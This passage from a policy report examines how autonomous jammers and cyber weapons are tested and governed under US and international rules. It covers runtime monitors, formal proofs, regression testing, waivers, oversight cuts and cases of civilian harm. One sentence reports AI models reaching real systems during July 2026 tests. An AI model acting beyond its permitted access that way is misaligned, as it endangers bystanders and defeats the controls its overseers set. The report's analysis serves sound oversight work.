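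An enemy could exploit a monitor too. Tate gives the example of an attacker who repeatedly triggers a drone's collision-avoidance routine. Someone who knew a jammer's protected frequencies might operate a radar on a frequency close to one of them, so that the monitor kept blocking the best response. Testers therefore have to attack the monitor and the controller together, even if each has passed its tests alone.

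### Formal proof

Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a design has a stated property. One form, model checking, uses software to explore every state that a simplified model of the system can reach. In another, theorem proving, engineers use software to build a proof. Theorem proving can handle larger designs but requires more expert work.

For example, suppose the jammer in the second row of the table above can choose among ten frequencies, and the model records its selected frequency, the frequency the checking program last approved, and whether the jammer is idle, approved or transmitting. That gives at most 300 states (10 × 10 × 3). The property to prove is that the selected and approved frequencies match whenever the jammer transmits.

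A model checker might find this sequence: the jammer selects frequency 7, the program approves it, the jammer changes to frequency 3, and transmission begins. Engineers could fix the fault by locking the selection from approval until transmission ends, then run the check again. If it finds no violation, the property holds for every order of events in the model. Bench tests could easily miss the original fault, because it occurs only when the frequency changes in the brief gap between approval and transmission.

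However, the number of states grows quickly. Twenty independent yes-or-no variables have about a million combinations, and forty have about a trillion. The Department of Defense also lists the cost of experts and tools as a drawback and notes that formal methods may not suit complex interactions with the physical world. For example, even a correct proof about commanded frequencies would not cover the amplifier's unwanted signal at 243 MHz.

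The monitor is usually the best part of the system to prove correct, because it is small and has simple rules. It is much harder to prove that a cognitive jammer will defeat an unfamiliar radar, because nobody can write down how that radar behaves. Proof is therefore better at showing that a system stays within its limits than at showing that it is effective, and an assurance case has to treat these claims separately.

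### Testing after fielding

The Department of Defense expects future autonomous systems to need testing after the armed forces accept them, partly because many of the most serious failures are very rare. It recommends continuous monitoring, regular trials in realistic scenarios and further red-team attacks. Porter and colleagues propose a built-in recorder, which could supply the good records that all of these need. The logs have to be secure, because an enemy might reconstruct the software by reading them or corrupt its future training by altering them.

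After an update, testers rerun earlier tests to check whether the change broke anything. This is called regression testing, and on hardware it soon uses up the available time. If a laboratory has 10,000 stored scenarios of one minute each, a single test bench needs almost seven days to run them all, which barely fits a weekly update schedule. With daily updates, the bench can run at most 1,440 scenarios between updates, so testers have to choose which ones to run.

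Separating the software into parts helps engineers decide how much to retest after a change. The Department of Defense recommends isolating critical code so that most updates need only limited tests. An assurance case makes the choice of tests more precise, because engineers can trace which sub-claims rely on the part they changed. A new colour on the operator's display might need only a brief check, as long as the isolation holds. Adding a radar to the threat library would call for tests against that radar and any similar ones. Retraining the neural network can change its behaviour in any situation, so it would justify running the full set of scenarios and a new red-team attack. A change to the monitor would require a new proof.

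No such rule fits a system that changes itself during use. Porter and colleagues advised the Pentagon in 2020 not to pursue these systems for now. They preferred to record new experiences, have people check them, retrain the system in batches and test the result before sending it to every unit. For any continuously learning system the Pentagon did field, they proposed checks at three levels: simple diagnostics by the unit that uses it, less frequent examinations by an expert, and formal tests of upgrades for the whole force.

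One of their arguments was that systems learn too slowly in real time. OpenAI's Dota program needed 10,000 years of play to reach a level that a person reaches in about 10,000 hours. This argument is weaker for a jammer that learns a narrow task, since the simulated radar in the first section adapted within seconds. Their other argument still applies, because rapid learning can make a system worse as well as better, and nobody can rerun the tests during a fight.

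Porter and colleagues also suggest fielding dangerous systems in stages, as hospitals do with trainee surgeons. The system first performs its least risky task under supervision and records what it would have done in riskier ones. This would suit a network defender well, since it could send alerts for six months and log every machine it would have isolated. Analysts could then count how many of those machines were healthy. A jammer could log the signals it would have sent, but the log would not show how the radar would have reacted, which is also a limitation of testing against a recording.

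### The Pentagon's testing dilemma

In *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, Schmidt and Guertin (2026) argue that the American armed forces can now field software faster than anyone can assess it, because test organisations were designed for hardware that rarely changes. Both men have led the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E. Software increasingly determines what a weapon can do. A drone can switch from reconnaissance to electronic attack by loading different code, and the Navy updated its Aegis combat system at sea in 2024. But an update can also break something that used to work, and because weapons increasingly depend on one another's data, a fault in one can spread to others.

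Schmidt and Guertin propose building testing into software development. Every change to the code would trigger automatic regression and security checks. Where feasible, a new version would go first to a limited group of users, and engineers could quickly restore the old one if problems appeared. Schmidt and Guertin also want better simulations, but warn that trust in them takes time to build. Developers of the F-35's simulation environment had to abandon their first design, and the replacement was ready only after manufacturers had built more than 1,000 aircraft.

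The 2025 guidebook takes a similar view. It recommends starting tests early in development, automating them, and having developers, testers and safety experts work together throughout a system's life. It also notes that contracts may not provide for this and that Pentagon policy does not always support it. Hobson, Werner and colleagues at DOT&E had earlier reached much the same conclusion in *Proven Warfighting Capabilities Delivered at the Speed of Need*. They wrote that one large test before full production does not suit modern software, and asked whether AI testing should ever end.

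Continuous testing can become an excuse to field a system too early. If testing never ends, a manager under pressure can always promise to run a missing test later instead of delaying the system. Schmidt and Guertin criticise this culture of "field it fast and fix it later". They mention troops who discovered only after fielding that a drone could not link to a Navy ship, or that an AI guidance system failed under jamming.

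Former heads of DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, reply that independent testing makes fielding faster in the long run, because faults found early are cheaper to fix and troops are quicker to use equipment they trust. This is plausible, but they offer examples rather than a comparison of programmes, and their former jobs give them an obvious sympathy for this view. Their argument also depends on someone outside the programme having the authority and staff to object, and the Pentagon has sharply cut DOT&E.

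Delay is also risky, since an aircrew without the new jammer must fly with the old one. A reasonable compromise is to sort the claims in the assurance case by what happens if they are wrong. Claims about irreversible harm, such as jamming a distress channel or letting malicious code escape, should have strong evidence before the weapon is fielded. The armed forces could accept more uncertainty about how well a jammer works if crews know about that uncertainty and have another way to protect themselves.

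Restoring an old version can repair a faulty display or an overactive network defense system, but it cannot recall code that has spread to other networks or erase what an enemy has learned about a jamming technique. Peacetime experience is also a poor guide to war, since a jammer could work without a fault for five years and never encounter the radar mode it was built to defeat.

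## What testing do current rules require?

The United States has separate rules for autonomous electronic-warfare and cyber weapons. An autonomous jammer comes under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, while a program that attacks enemy networks comes under Instruction 3600.03, which took effect on 15 July 2026. Both documents require testing, but neither sets a number of trials or a maximum failure rate. Neither seems to cover a program that defends the Pentagon's own networks.

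The directive also requires senior review of some autonomous weapons, which means that top Pentagon officials have to approve them before development and again before fielding. For four typical systems, the rules work out like this:

| System | Directive's testing duties | Senior review | Instruction 3600.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jammer that selects which enemy radars to jam | Yes | No | Only if it also opens a way into a network |
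| Drone that selects enemy radars and fires missiles at them | Yes | Yes | No |
| Program that attacks enemy networks | No | No | Yes |
| Program that isolates infected computers on American military networks | No | No | Apparently not |

### How the directive treats jammers

The current edition of the Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) covers non-lethal and non-kinetic force as well as bombs and missiles. Jamming is non-kinetic because it works by radiating energy rather than by impact or explosion, so a jammer that selects its own targets is an autonomous weapon under the directive.

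The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff carry out each senior review, joined by the under secretary for research for the review before development and the under secretary for acquisition for the review before fielding. The reviewers verify, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to anything that isn't a target, that the test plans are good enough, and that lawyers have examined the weapon.

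Jammers usually don't have to go through this step because the directive exempts autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel (equipment, not people). The first edition, from 2012, gave "some forms of electronic attack" as an example. The 2023 edition dropped the example but kept the exemption. Two other exemptions, for weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles, apply only if an operator can stop the weapon. The exemption for jammers has no such condition.

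Pentagon acquisition rules must require each programme to record why its weapon qualifies for the exemption, before development and again before fielding. A commander also needs approval to later use the jammer in a way the exemption doesn't cover, such as connecting it to a launcher that fires at whatever radar the jammer selects.

An exempt jammer still has to meet most of the directive's design rules. It must complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or ask the operator before continuing. But senior officials outside the programme don't have to check that it meets these rules.

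### The testing duties

Section 3 of the directive sets testing requirements for every autonomous weapon the directive covers, including weapons exempt from senior review and those that the Pentagon's central test offices do not oversee. These requirements still apply if the deputy secretary waives senior review because of an urgent military need.

Before fielding a weapon, the armed service that owns it has to check its hardware and software and carry out realistic developmental and operational testing. This includes repeatedly testing the weapon's resistance to cyberattack and analysing emergent behaviour, such as two friendly jammers each raising power in response to the other. Testers also have to confirm that any AI is robust "according to design requirements", but a weapon can meet that standard even if the requirements are inadequate. For example, if engineers specify 200 known radars,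 a jammer can pass and still fail against a radar that isn't on the list.

Testers must also confirm that the weapon's algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". In one possible test, they would give the engineers a recording of an unfamiliar radar and measure the time until the jammer responds correctly. The directive does not define "rapidly", and the measured time depends on whether it includes retesting. If engineers retrain the jammer in a day and then spend nearly seven days running the full set of stored scenarios from the previous section on one bench, the fleet waits about eight days.

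After the first operational test, the owning service has to test any change to make sure that critical safety features still work, using automated tools and simulation wherever feasible. Testers look for new "operating states", and the operational test office, DOT&E, can order extra tests of each one. If an update changes how the system moves between states, the whole system may need another operational test.

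Suppose a jammer has four states: listening, identifying, jamming and silent. A table of every possible move from one state to another, including staying put, has 16 entries. The design might forbid the jammer to go straight from listening to jamming, because it would then jam something it had not identified. An update adds a fifth state, in which the jammer coordinates with a neighbouring aircraft. The table grows to 25 entries, and testers have to examine the nine new ones as well as the new state itself. Two of the new moves together might let the jammer go from listening to coordinating and then to jamming, which bypasses the original prohibition.

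The directive leaves open how much testing is enough. It requires "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected and rarely fail. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still carrying out the mission, rather than reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging. It sets no minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but makes the under secretary for research responsible for setting them. A programme's managers could stop after 100 trials without a failure, or after 3,000, and claim compliance either way. By the formula in the second section, 100 such trials show with 95% confidence only that the failure probability is below about 3%.

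In December 2024, the Pentagon issued a manual with more detailed procedures, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled and Autonomous Systems*. It adds to the directive's requirements without replacing them.

### A jammer that learns in use

Section 3 of the directive has no separate rule for a system that learns in use, so whether such a system needs new testing depends on what counts as a new operating state. The directive defines a state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". Read literally, that includes every number the system adjusts as it learns, so each adjustment would create a new state that might need testing. The simulated radar in the first section adapted within seconds, and no test organisation could keep up with a weapon that changed that fast.

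On a looser reading, "jamming" is a single state no matter how much the jammer learns while in it. The jammer could then lose its response to a missile-guidance radar, through the catastrophic forgetting described earlier, without entering a new state. This reading would therefore miss the failures that matter most, but the literal reading is unworkable.

Two other duties partly fill the gap. The owning service has to test "any further changes to the system", which could include changes the system makes to itself. It also has to watch for changes in the system's design or surroundings that call for more testing. The easiest way to comply is probably to retrain the jammer in batches on the ground, as Porter and colleagues recommended.

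A jammer that has to learn during a flight is a harder case. Its developers could test the learning process against many simulated opponents and use a runtime monitor to keep its transmissions within fixed limits. Testers would then know how the jammer tends to change and what it can never do, but not how it will behave after a particular hour of learning. The directive neither allows nor forbids this approach, so DOT&E and the owning service would decide whether to accept it.

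### Why the directive leaves out cyber

The directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities" without giving a reason. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the 2012 edition, explained the exclusion in *Army of None* (2018). The drafters thought autonomous cyber weapons were important, but a new policy on autonomy was already hard to get through the bureaucracy. Including cyber would have involved so many more offices that the Pentagon might have ended up with no policy at all.

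This is a credible account of how a large organisation works, but it isn't an argument that autonomous cyber weapons need less oversight. The Pentagon kept the exclusion when it revised the directive in 2023. According to Breaking Defense, Michael Horowitz, the official then responsible for the policy, told reporters that the revisions were relatively minor clarifications, made at that time because the Pentagon has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years.

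Horowitz also pointed out that the directive doesn't ban any particular weapon and doesn't cover science and technology work. A research project such as DARPA's Adaptive Radar Countermeasures could therefore build and try out a learning jammer without senior review, even if no exemption applied.

### Instruction 3600.03

Offensive cyber weapons have their own testing rules in *Test and Evaluation of Cyberspace Effects and Enabling Capabilities* (2026), an instruction from the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense). The instruction replaced a 2022 version whose circulation the Pentagon had restricted, so outsiders can now read the main requirements.

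The instruction covers cyber effects capabilities, meaning software or hardware built to disrupt, degrade, destroy or manipulate systems through computer networks, or to gain the access needed to do so. It explicitly includes any code that uses decision logic to cause an attack effect, whether people wrote the logic or it comes from machine learning. It also includes tools that enter a network by radio. A transmitter that feeds false data into an enemy air-defence network could therefore come under this instruction, while one that only jams the network's radio links would come under Directive 3000.09.

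The instruction does not apply to the National Security Agency's tools for intercepting communications or to publicly available software that nobody has modified. An open AI model used exactly as published might qualify for the second exclusion, but the code that connects it to an attack would not. The definition also covers only attack and exploitation, where exploitation means entering networks to gather information or prepare for later attacks. It therefore leaves out a program that isolates infected computers on the Pentagon's own network, although the Swedish experiment showed how much harm such a program can do. Its developers would have to follow the general rules for testing military software, but there seems to be no specific rule for the autonomous part.

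The instruction's central table lists 23 test considerations, one of which has three parts. It shows which kinds of cyber weapon each normally applies to, and whether testers might observe it on friendly, enemy or other networks. Many are familiar from any weapon, such as reliability, training and ease of maintenance. The following are more specific to cyber weapons, with an example of each for a program that finds its own way through an enemy network:

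| Consideration | What testers examine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Whether anyone could work out who made or used the weapon, and why | The code contains a phrase that appears in an earlier American tool |
| Collateral damage | Harm to systems, people or organisations that are not targets | The program reaches a hospital that shares a supplier with the target |
| Co-optability | Whether others could take over or reuse the weapon, and how much effort they would need | The defenders capture a copy and send it back |
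| Detectability | Whether anyone can discover the weapon | The program searches so quickly that it sets off an alarm |
| Mission environment | The conditions and threats it will meet | The target installed an update last week |

The Pentagon publishes only the headings and some definitions. The standards, measurements and methods are in a companion guidebook on a website that only authorised people can use. Outsiders can therefore see that testers assess collateral damage, but not what result would cause a weapon to fail the test.

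Testing follows a set order:

1. The test organisation carries out a formal hazard assessment before it finishes the test plan. It looks for ways the weapon could affect critical infrastructure and other systems whose failure would be disastrous, including nuclear weapons, the networks that control them and the power systems they rely on. It uses the results to set strict limits on the test.
2. It adapts the list of considerations to the weapon and the mission, and gives detailed written reasons for leaving any out.
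3. After approving the adapted list, it runs the tests. The instruction encourages it to use the National Cyber Range Complex, a group of closed test networks that Pentagon organisations can use free of charge.
4. It reports which considerations it could not test properly, and why. Independent evaluators record the conditions under which the weapon would fail.
5. Once the weapon is in use, evaluators continue to assess it with data from real operations.

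The hazard assessment looks more valuable after the July 2026 incidents described earlier, in which AI models reached real systems during tests. A team that had listed in advance what its models could reach over the internet might have restricted their access or monitored the test more closely.

The instruction's rules on retesting are weaker. When developers modify a cyber weapon, or when its target changes, they should review the risks and recommend whether to test again. A senior official in their own organisation decides. Under the directive, a new operating state can trigger its own tests, but the instruction has no similar rule. It also doesn't specify whether changes a program makes by learning count as modifications.

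The instruction also has no requirements about human control, and does not mention human judgment, autonomy or an operator's ability to stop the weapon. Testers could examine some of this under "command and control" or "usability", and a thorough team probably would. But a program that nobody could recall after launch would not violate the instruction for that reason alone. The instruction requires testers to follow the Pentagon's manuals on testing software and survivability. It covers AI-enabled weapons but does not list the 2024 manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems, which may be an oversight.

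### When commanders can skip tests

In an emergency, a combatant commander, who leads American forces in a region or in a field such as cyberspace, can waive "one or more, but not all" of the considerations when using the weapon under their own authority. If the weapon is used under Cyber Command's authority, the commander must ask the head of Cyber Command for a waiver. But another passage lets the head of Cyber Command approve or refuse all waiver requests from other commanders, so it isn't entirely clear when a regional commander can act alone.

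The instruction names no consideration that commanders must always keep. Read literally, it would let a commander waive the collateral damage, safety and reliability considerations together, as long as another, such as training, remained. It includes a warning that waivers must not become a way around the whole framework. This may discourage such a request but does not rule it out.

Waivers only postpone tests. The organisation responsible for the weapon must complete the missing tests later and report any unintended consequences each year. But the standard form lets a commander request a waiver of unlimited length, although Cyber Command decides how long to grant. Late testing is also of limited use for a program that spreads, because a collateral-damage test run after the program has reached a hospital can help explain what happened but cannot prevent it.

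### The overdue revision of the directive

On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered a new edition of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September. No new edition appears to have been public by 8 December, so the 2023 edition remains the best guide to current policy, though the Pentagon may have written a new version without releasing it.

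The memorandum gives some idea of what a revision might contain. It calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of unnecessary barriers, but also for AI systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines robustness to include performance outside a system's intended operating conditions, which for a jammer could mean facing radars missing from its library. Controllability means being able to monitor a system and correct it as needed. The memorandum doesn't specify how quickly the correction must happen, though speed is the hard part of correcting a jammer.

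Other parts of the memorandum would affect testing more directly. It bars companies from materially changing an AI system that the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval, which would help testers be sure that the version in service is the one they tested. It also calls for plans for an AI test range and orders standard methods for testing national-security AI within 120 days, though officials need to publish the methods only "where appropriate". The memorandum does not address the exclusion of cyberspace capabilities or the exemption for jammers.

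The president also wants the directive reviewed every year instead of every ten. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, said that a policy on this technology could be out of date in six months. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, feared that the Pentagon would rush, and asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter what the revision would consider. Horowitz, who has left the Pentagon, was less worried and trusted the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the directive's definitions rather than replacing them.

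A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop when the armed forces use autonomous capabilities. If "in the loop" means approving each action, the claim conflicts with the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon. The official may have meant that a person decides to switch the weapon on.

A revised directive may also have to cover a new organisation, the Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon plans to have it working by October 2027. The command would combine the armed forces' scattered drone projects, and officials want Congress to let it buy equipment much as a military service does. The current directive gives most testing duties to the services, defence agencies and Special Operations Command. If the new command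 develops its own weapons, the directive should explicitly give it the same duties.

### The Senate's proposed rules

Congress could put the rules into law, where a defence secretary could not change them. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules on autonomous weapons as part of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the text would make the directive's review process law and set criteria for testing. Operators would need ways to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The weapon would have to record the data and logic it used to select targets, and the Pentagon would have to keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

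The last two provisions could be very useful for fast systems. The selection records may be the only way to find out why a jammer interfered with a friendly radio, and near misses would reveal faults that had not yet caused harm.

The proposal urged the Pentagon to make the greatest possible use of autonomy and AI, so it was not simply an attempt to slow the department down. Republicans on the committee accepted text that largely followed a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep people in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

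By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, while the Senate version was still the committee text, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). That month, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong limits on military AI in the final law.

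The rules had not become law by 8 December, when both chambers released new texts. *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026) describes the House committee's text as final, although Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the chambers still had differences to settle. In the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the parts on buying weapons and on research and testing list no general rules for autonomous weapons, though they do list narrower provisions, such as autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships, standards for autonomous defences against small drones, and regional test centres. The lack of general rules there is a bad sign for the Senate's proposal, but it is not conclusive, because Congress often puts rules on AI in other parts of the bill.

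### Who checks that the rules are followed?

Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E) develops standards for operational testing, approves the test plans for major weapons, evaluates whether programmes met the standards, and can order extra tests when a weapon's behaviour changes. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, and ended its contractor support. He argued that much of its work was redundant or not required by law, and expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

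Breaking Defense reported that some of DOT&E's remaining staff are already working outside their expertise. Fewer staff could still be enough if the armed services did the work well and DOT&E only had to check it. The Arms Control Association reports that the administration's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. But the Senate's proposal would make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against adaptive enemies. The December bill includes a section on the office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports.

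Outsiders can rarely tell whether the Pentagon has followed its rules for a particular weapon. When asked about reviews under Directive 3000.09, a spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on any specific system. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report in which the GAO found that military AI projects did not always closely follow the Pentagon's own AI guidelines. The finding is not specifically about jammers or cyber weapons, but it is relevant because the directive requires autonomous weapons with AI to follow the department's ethical principles, one of which calls for testing throughout a system's life.

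### British and international rules

*Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936), a British Ministry of Defence directive from November 2024, covers AI throughout the armed forces, not only in weapons, from planning and design to testing and use. It should therefore cover a network-defence system that learns, which neither of the two American documents seems to cover. However, a fast jammer with hand-written rules might not count as AI, whereas Directive 3000.09 covers any autonomous weapon however its software works. JSP 936 also requires each major part of the ministry to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. Britain says that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any.

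International law also requires legal reviews. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The wording is broad enough to cover jammers and offensive code. Britain is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but its own policy requires legal reviews, including for jammers that do not go through senior review.

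Article 36 does not prescribe any tests or require states to publish their reviews. Lawyers still need test results, because they cannot judge whether a weapon can distinguish military from civilian targets without knowing how it behaves. If a weapon learns in use, its behavior may change so that their conclusion no longer holds, and the article does not specify when a state must review the weapon again.

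United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have so far produced no treaty. Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions need consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations, but the vote was not binding. Even an agreement might leave most jammers and cyber weapons subject only to national rules, because they fall outside the expert group's definition described in the first section.

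## How much testing should they get compared with other AI weapons?

Jammers and cyber weapons may need less testing than armed drones because they seldom kill anyone directly, or more because people often cannot catch their mistakes in time. A third view is that the amount of testing should depend only on the possible harm, whatever weapon causes it. The Pentagon's main safety standard considers both the possible harm and how much outside control there is over the weapon. Under it, a jammer that could endanger an airliner needs the same scrutiny as a drone that fires by itself, while a program that only isolates office computers needs much less.

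### The case for less testing

Many effects of these weapons end when somebody switches the weapon off. A radar works again once the jamming stops, and an administrator can reconnect an isolated computer. The intended target is also usually equipment rather than people. Both points are consistent with the exemption of most jammers from senior review, although exempt weapons still need testing.

Testing also takes time, during which crews fly with older equipment. Suppose a new jammer would reduce the chance of losing an aircraft from 2% to 1% per mission. If a force flies 1,000 missions during three extra months of testing, it would lose about ten more aircraft than it would have with the new jammer. The extra tests are worthwhile only if they prevent a greater loss. The same delay would lead to far fewer losses in peacetime, so this argument is strongest during a war.

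People who argue for lighter testing tend to want speed rather than less testing as such. An article in War on the Rocks (2025) predicted that victory would depend less on a few expensive weapons than on adaptable fleets with frequent software updates. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande warn that endless caution carries its own risk, because Russia is already using autonomous systems in Ukraine and learning from every engagement. They want American forces to experiment now, in training and exercises, and to study systematically where the systems fail. Their argument supports testing earlier and with real users, but gives little support to skipping tests.

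### The case for equal testing

On this view, the amount of testing should depend on the harm a mistake could do, whatever the type of weapon, because a jammer that disables an aircraft's navigation can kill passengers just as a missile can. A jammer for use over empty ocean would need less testing than the same jammer for use near an airport.

In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, worried that the Pentagon would slow itself down by treating all AI alike. He said that software for personnel matters should face very different tests from a weapon. The same principle applies to jammers and drones, though Wallin was not comparing them.

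Officials have to estimate a weapon's consequences before they decide how much to test it, but testing is one of the ways they learn about those consequences. For example, an offensive cyber program can look harmless if the test network doesn't include a hospital.

### The case for more testing

An operator who approves each strike can notice that a target is a school bus. Nobody can check a jammer's individual pulses this way, so testing has to find the faults a person might have caught. Any fault is also present in every copy of the software and may recur thousands of times before anyone notices. Jamming and malicious code can reach civilians far from the fighting, or lead an opponent to believe a larger attack has begun.

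The American National Academies say that testers must account for effects that cascade between AI systems in weapons, command networks and cyber networks. This applies to all military AI, but electronic-warfare and cyber weapons are unusually exposed to these effects because they act on the links between other systems.

The argument does not apply to every fast system. For example, if a jammer can transmit only on frequencies that neither civilians nor friendly units use, an uncaught mistake mostly endangers the jammer's own crew.

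### How many mistakes get through?

A simple calculation shows how much difference speed and supervision make. Let N be the number of decisions an hour, e the share that are wrong, and c the share of errors that a person catches:

wrong actions per hour = N × e × (1 − c)

These figures are invented for illustration:

| | Drone with a person approving strikes | Automatic system |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions an hour | 10 | 360,000 |
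| Error rate | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Errors an hour | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| Share a person catches | 90% | 0% |
| Wrong actions an hour | 0.01 | 3.6 |

The automatic system is a thousand times more accurate per decision, yet it takes 360 times as many wrong actions. The absence of a person accounts for only a factor of ten. The remaining factor of 36 comes from the system making 36,000 times as many decisions, which more than offsets its thousandfold advantage in accuracy.

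Whether 3.6 errors an hour is worse than 0.01 depends on how much harm each error does. Suppose half of the drone's wrong strikes kill one civilian each, which is one death every 200 hours. The automatic system would match that rate if one in 720 of its wrong actions killed someone. A jammer that picks the wrong frequency for a single pulse is almost certainly far below that level, but a program that disconnects machines in a hospital might not be.

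The average also doesn't show whether errors are isolated or come in bursts. At 100 decisions a second, 3.6 isolated errors an hour might each block a signal for a hundredth of a second, which would disrupt few receivers. The same average could come from one burst of 3,600 consecutive errors every thousand hours, which would block the signal for 36 seconds. Bursts are plausible because a jammer that misidentifies a civilian radar as an enemy one will probably repeat the error with every pulse. If 50 aircraft carry the same software and meet the same radar, they may all make the error at once.

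Speed lets testers run many trials quickly. By the formula in the second section, about 300,000 decisions without an error would show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in 100,000. A laboratory bench running at 100 decisions a second can make that many in 50 minutes. By comparison, showing that the drone's error rate is below 1% takes 299 engagements without an error, or about 30 hours at ten an hour. But 300,000 responses to the same few radars are not independent trials. Extra testing of a fast system should therefore cover a wider range of situations rather than add hours in the same ones.

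### Civil aviation and satellite navigation

The best-documented civilian harm from jamming involves satellite navigation. A GPS World report, *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming*, describes a complaint by Sweden and five neighbouring countries that Russian interference affected nearly 123,000 flights between January and April 2025. In April it affected more than 27% of flights in the region. Some of the interference was spoofing, in which false signals make a receiver miscalculate its position. The governing council of ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, expressed "grave concern" that June.

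Airlines' reports of jamming rose 67% worldwide between 2023 and 2025, and reports of spoofing rose 193%, according to Creamer Media's *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation* (2026). Yet the accident rate fell from 1.42 per million flights in 2024 to 1.32 in 2025, according to IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association. That suggests that crews usually cope by using other instruments. But the overall rate could hide a small increase in crashes, since one more among 38.7 million flights would have raised it by less than 0.03.

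A fatal crash in New Mexico shows how jamming can add to other dangers. Just before midnight on 13 May 2026, an air ambulance left Roswell to collect a patient. Eight minutes later, the pilots told controllers they had lost GPS. According to the official preliminary timeline, described by Ryan (2026) in *NTSB*, a controller asked the American military about a minute later to stop a nearby jamming operation. Three other aircraft had also lost GPS. ABC News' *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (2026) reports that the military complied, and that controllers let it resume jamming once the pilots had the airport in sight and planned to land visually. The air ambulance then hit a mountainside, killing all four people on board.

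Investigators have not determined the cause and expect to finish their report in 2027. Aviation authorities had warned pilots to expect jamming, and John Cox, a retired airline pilot, said that losing GPS should not by itself bring down an aircraft. The crash does show that a reversible effect can contribute to a situation with an irreversible outcome, but it doesn't prove that jamming kills.

It also shows the value of being able to stop jamming. A controller could reach the people running the jammers, who switched them off. Civilian controllers would need an equivalent way to stop an autonomous jammer in the same airspace, and testers could time how long a controller's request takes to work.

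None of these accounts suggests that the jammers chose their own targets. The accounts are evidence of how jamming can affect bystanders, but not of how often an autonomous jammer would affect them by mistake.

There are also legal reasons to doubt that jamming is harmless by nature. According to the Lieber Institute's *Jamming Enemy Weapon Systems and the Law of Targeting*, lawyers have traditionally not treated jamming a radio broadcast as an "attack", because nobody expects it to cause physical harm. But there are strong grounds for calling it an attack when jamming makes armed drones crash, especially if the falling drones could hurt civilians. Damage from a crash also remains after the jamming stops and the signal returns.

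### Hospitals, power and satellites

Cyber weapons have a worse record of harming bystanders than jammers do, as NotPetya showed. The WannaCry worm spread through British hospitals in 2017, although nothing suggests that its makers were aiming at them. Britain's National Audit Office estimated that the health service cancelled more than 19,000 appointments. The worm relied on an attack tool that had reportedly leaked from the US National Security Agency, so a state's weapon can cause harm after somebody else has taken it over.

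In December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine for several hours. Engineers restored it by operating switches by hand, which supports the view that the effects of cyberattacks are often reversible. But several hours without power can be too long for a patient who depends on a medical device at home.

An attack on a satellite network as Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 is a closer parallel to a military cyber weapon that does damage beyond its target. The network served Ukrainian forces and customers elsewhere in Europe. The attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems, and operators could no longer remotely monitor about 5,800 wind turbines in central Europe. The turbines kept running, but many modems needed replacing.

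Like NotPetya, these programs did not reason about what to do. The cases show how severe the harm from a cyber weapon can be, but not whether a program that chooses its own route would do more damage, or less because it could recognise a hospital's network and leave it.

Governments also disagree about which of these effects the law of war restricts. Biggio and Kastelic (2026), in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, describe a broad interpretation under which disabling a system counts as an attack even without physical damage. If test teams adopted this interpretation, they would have to record every civilian system that lost a function, not only those that were physically damaged.

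### When the other side misreads the effect

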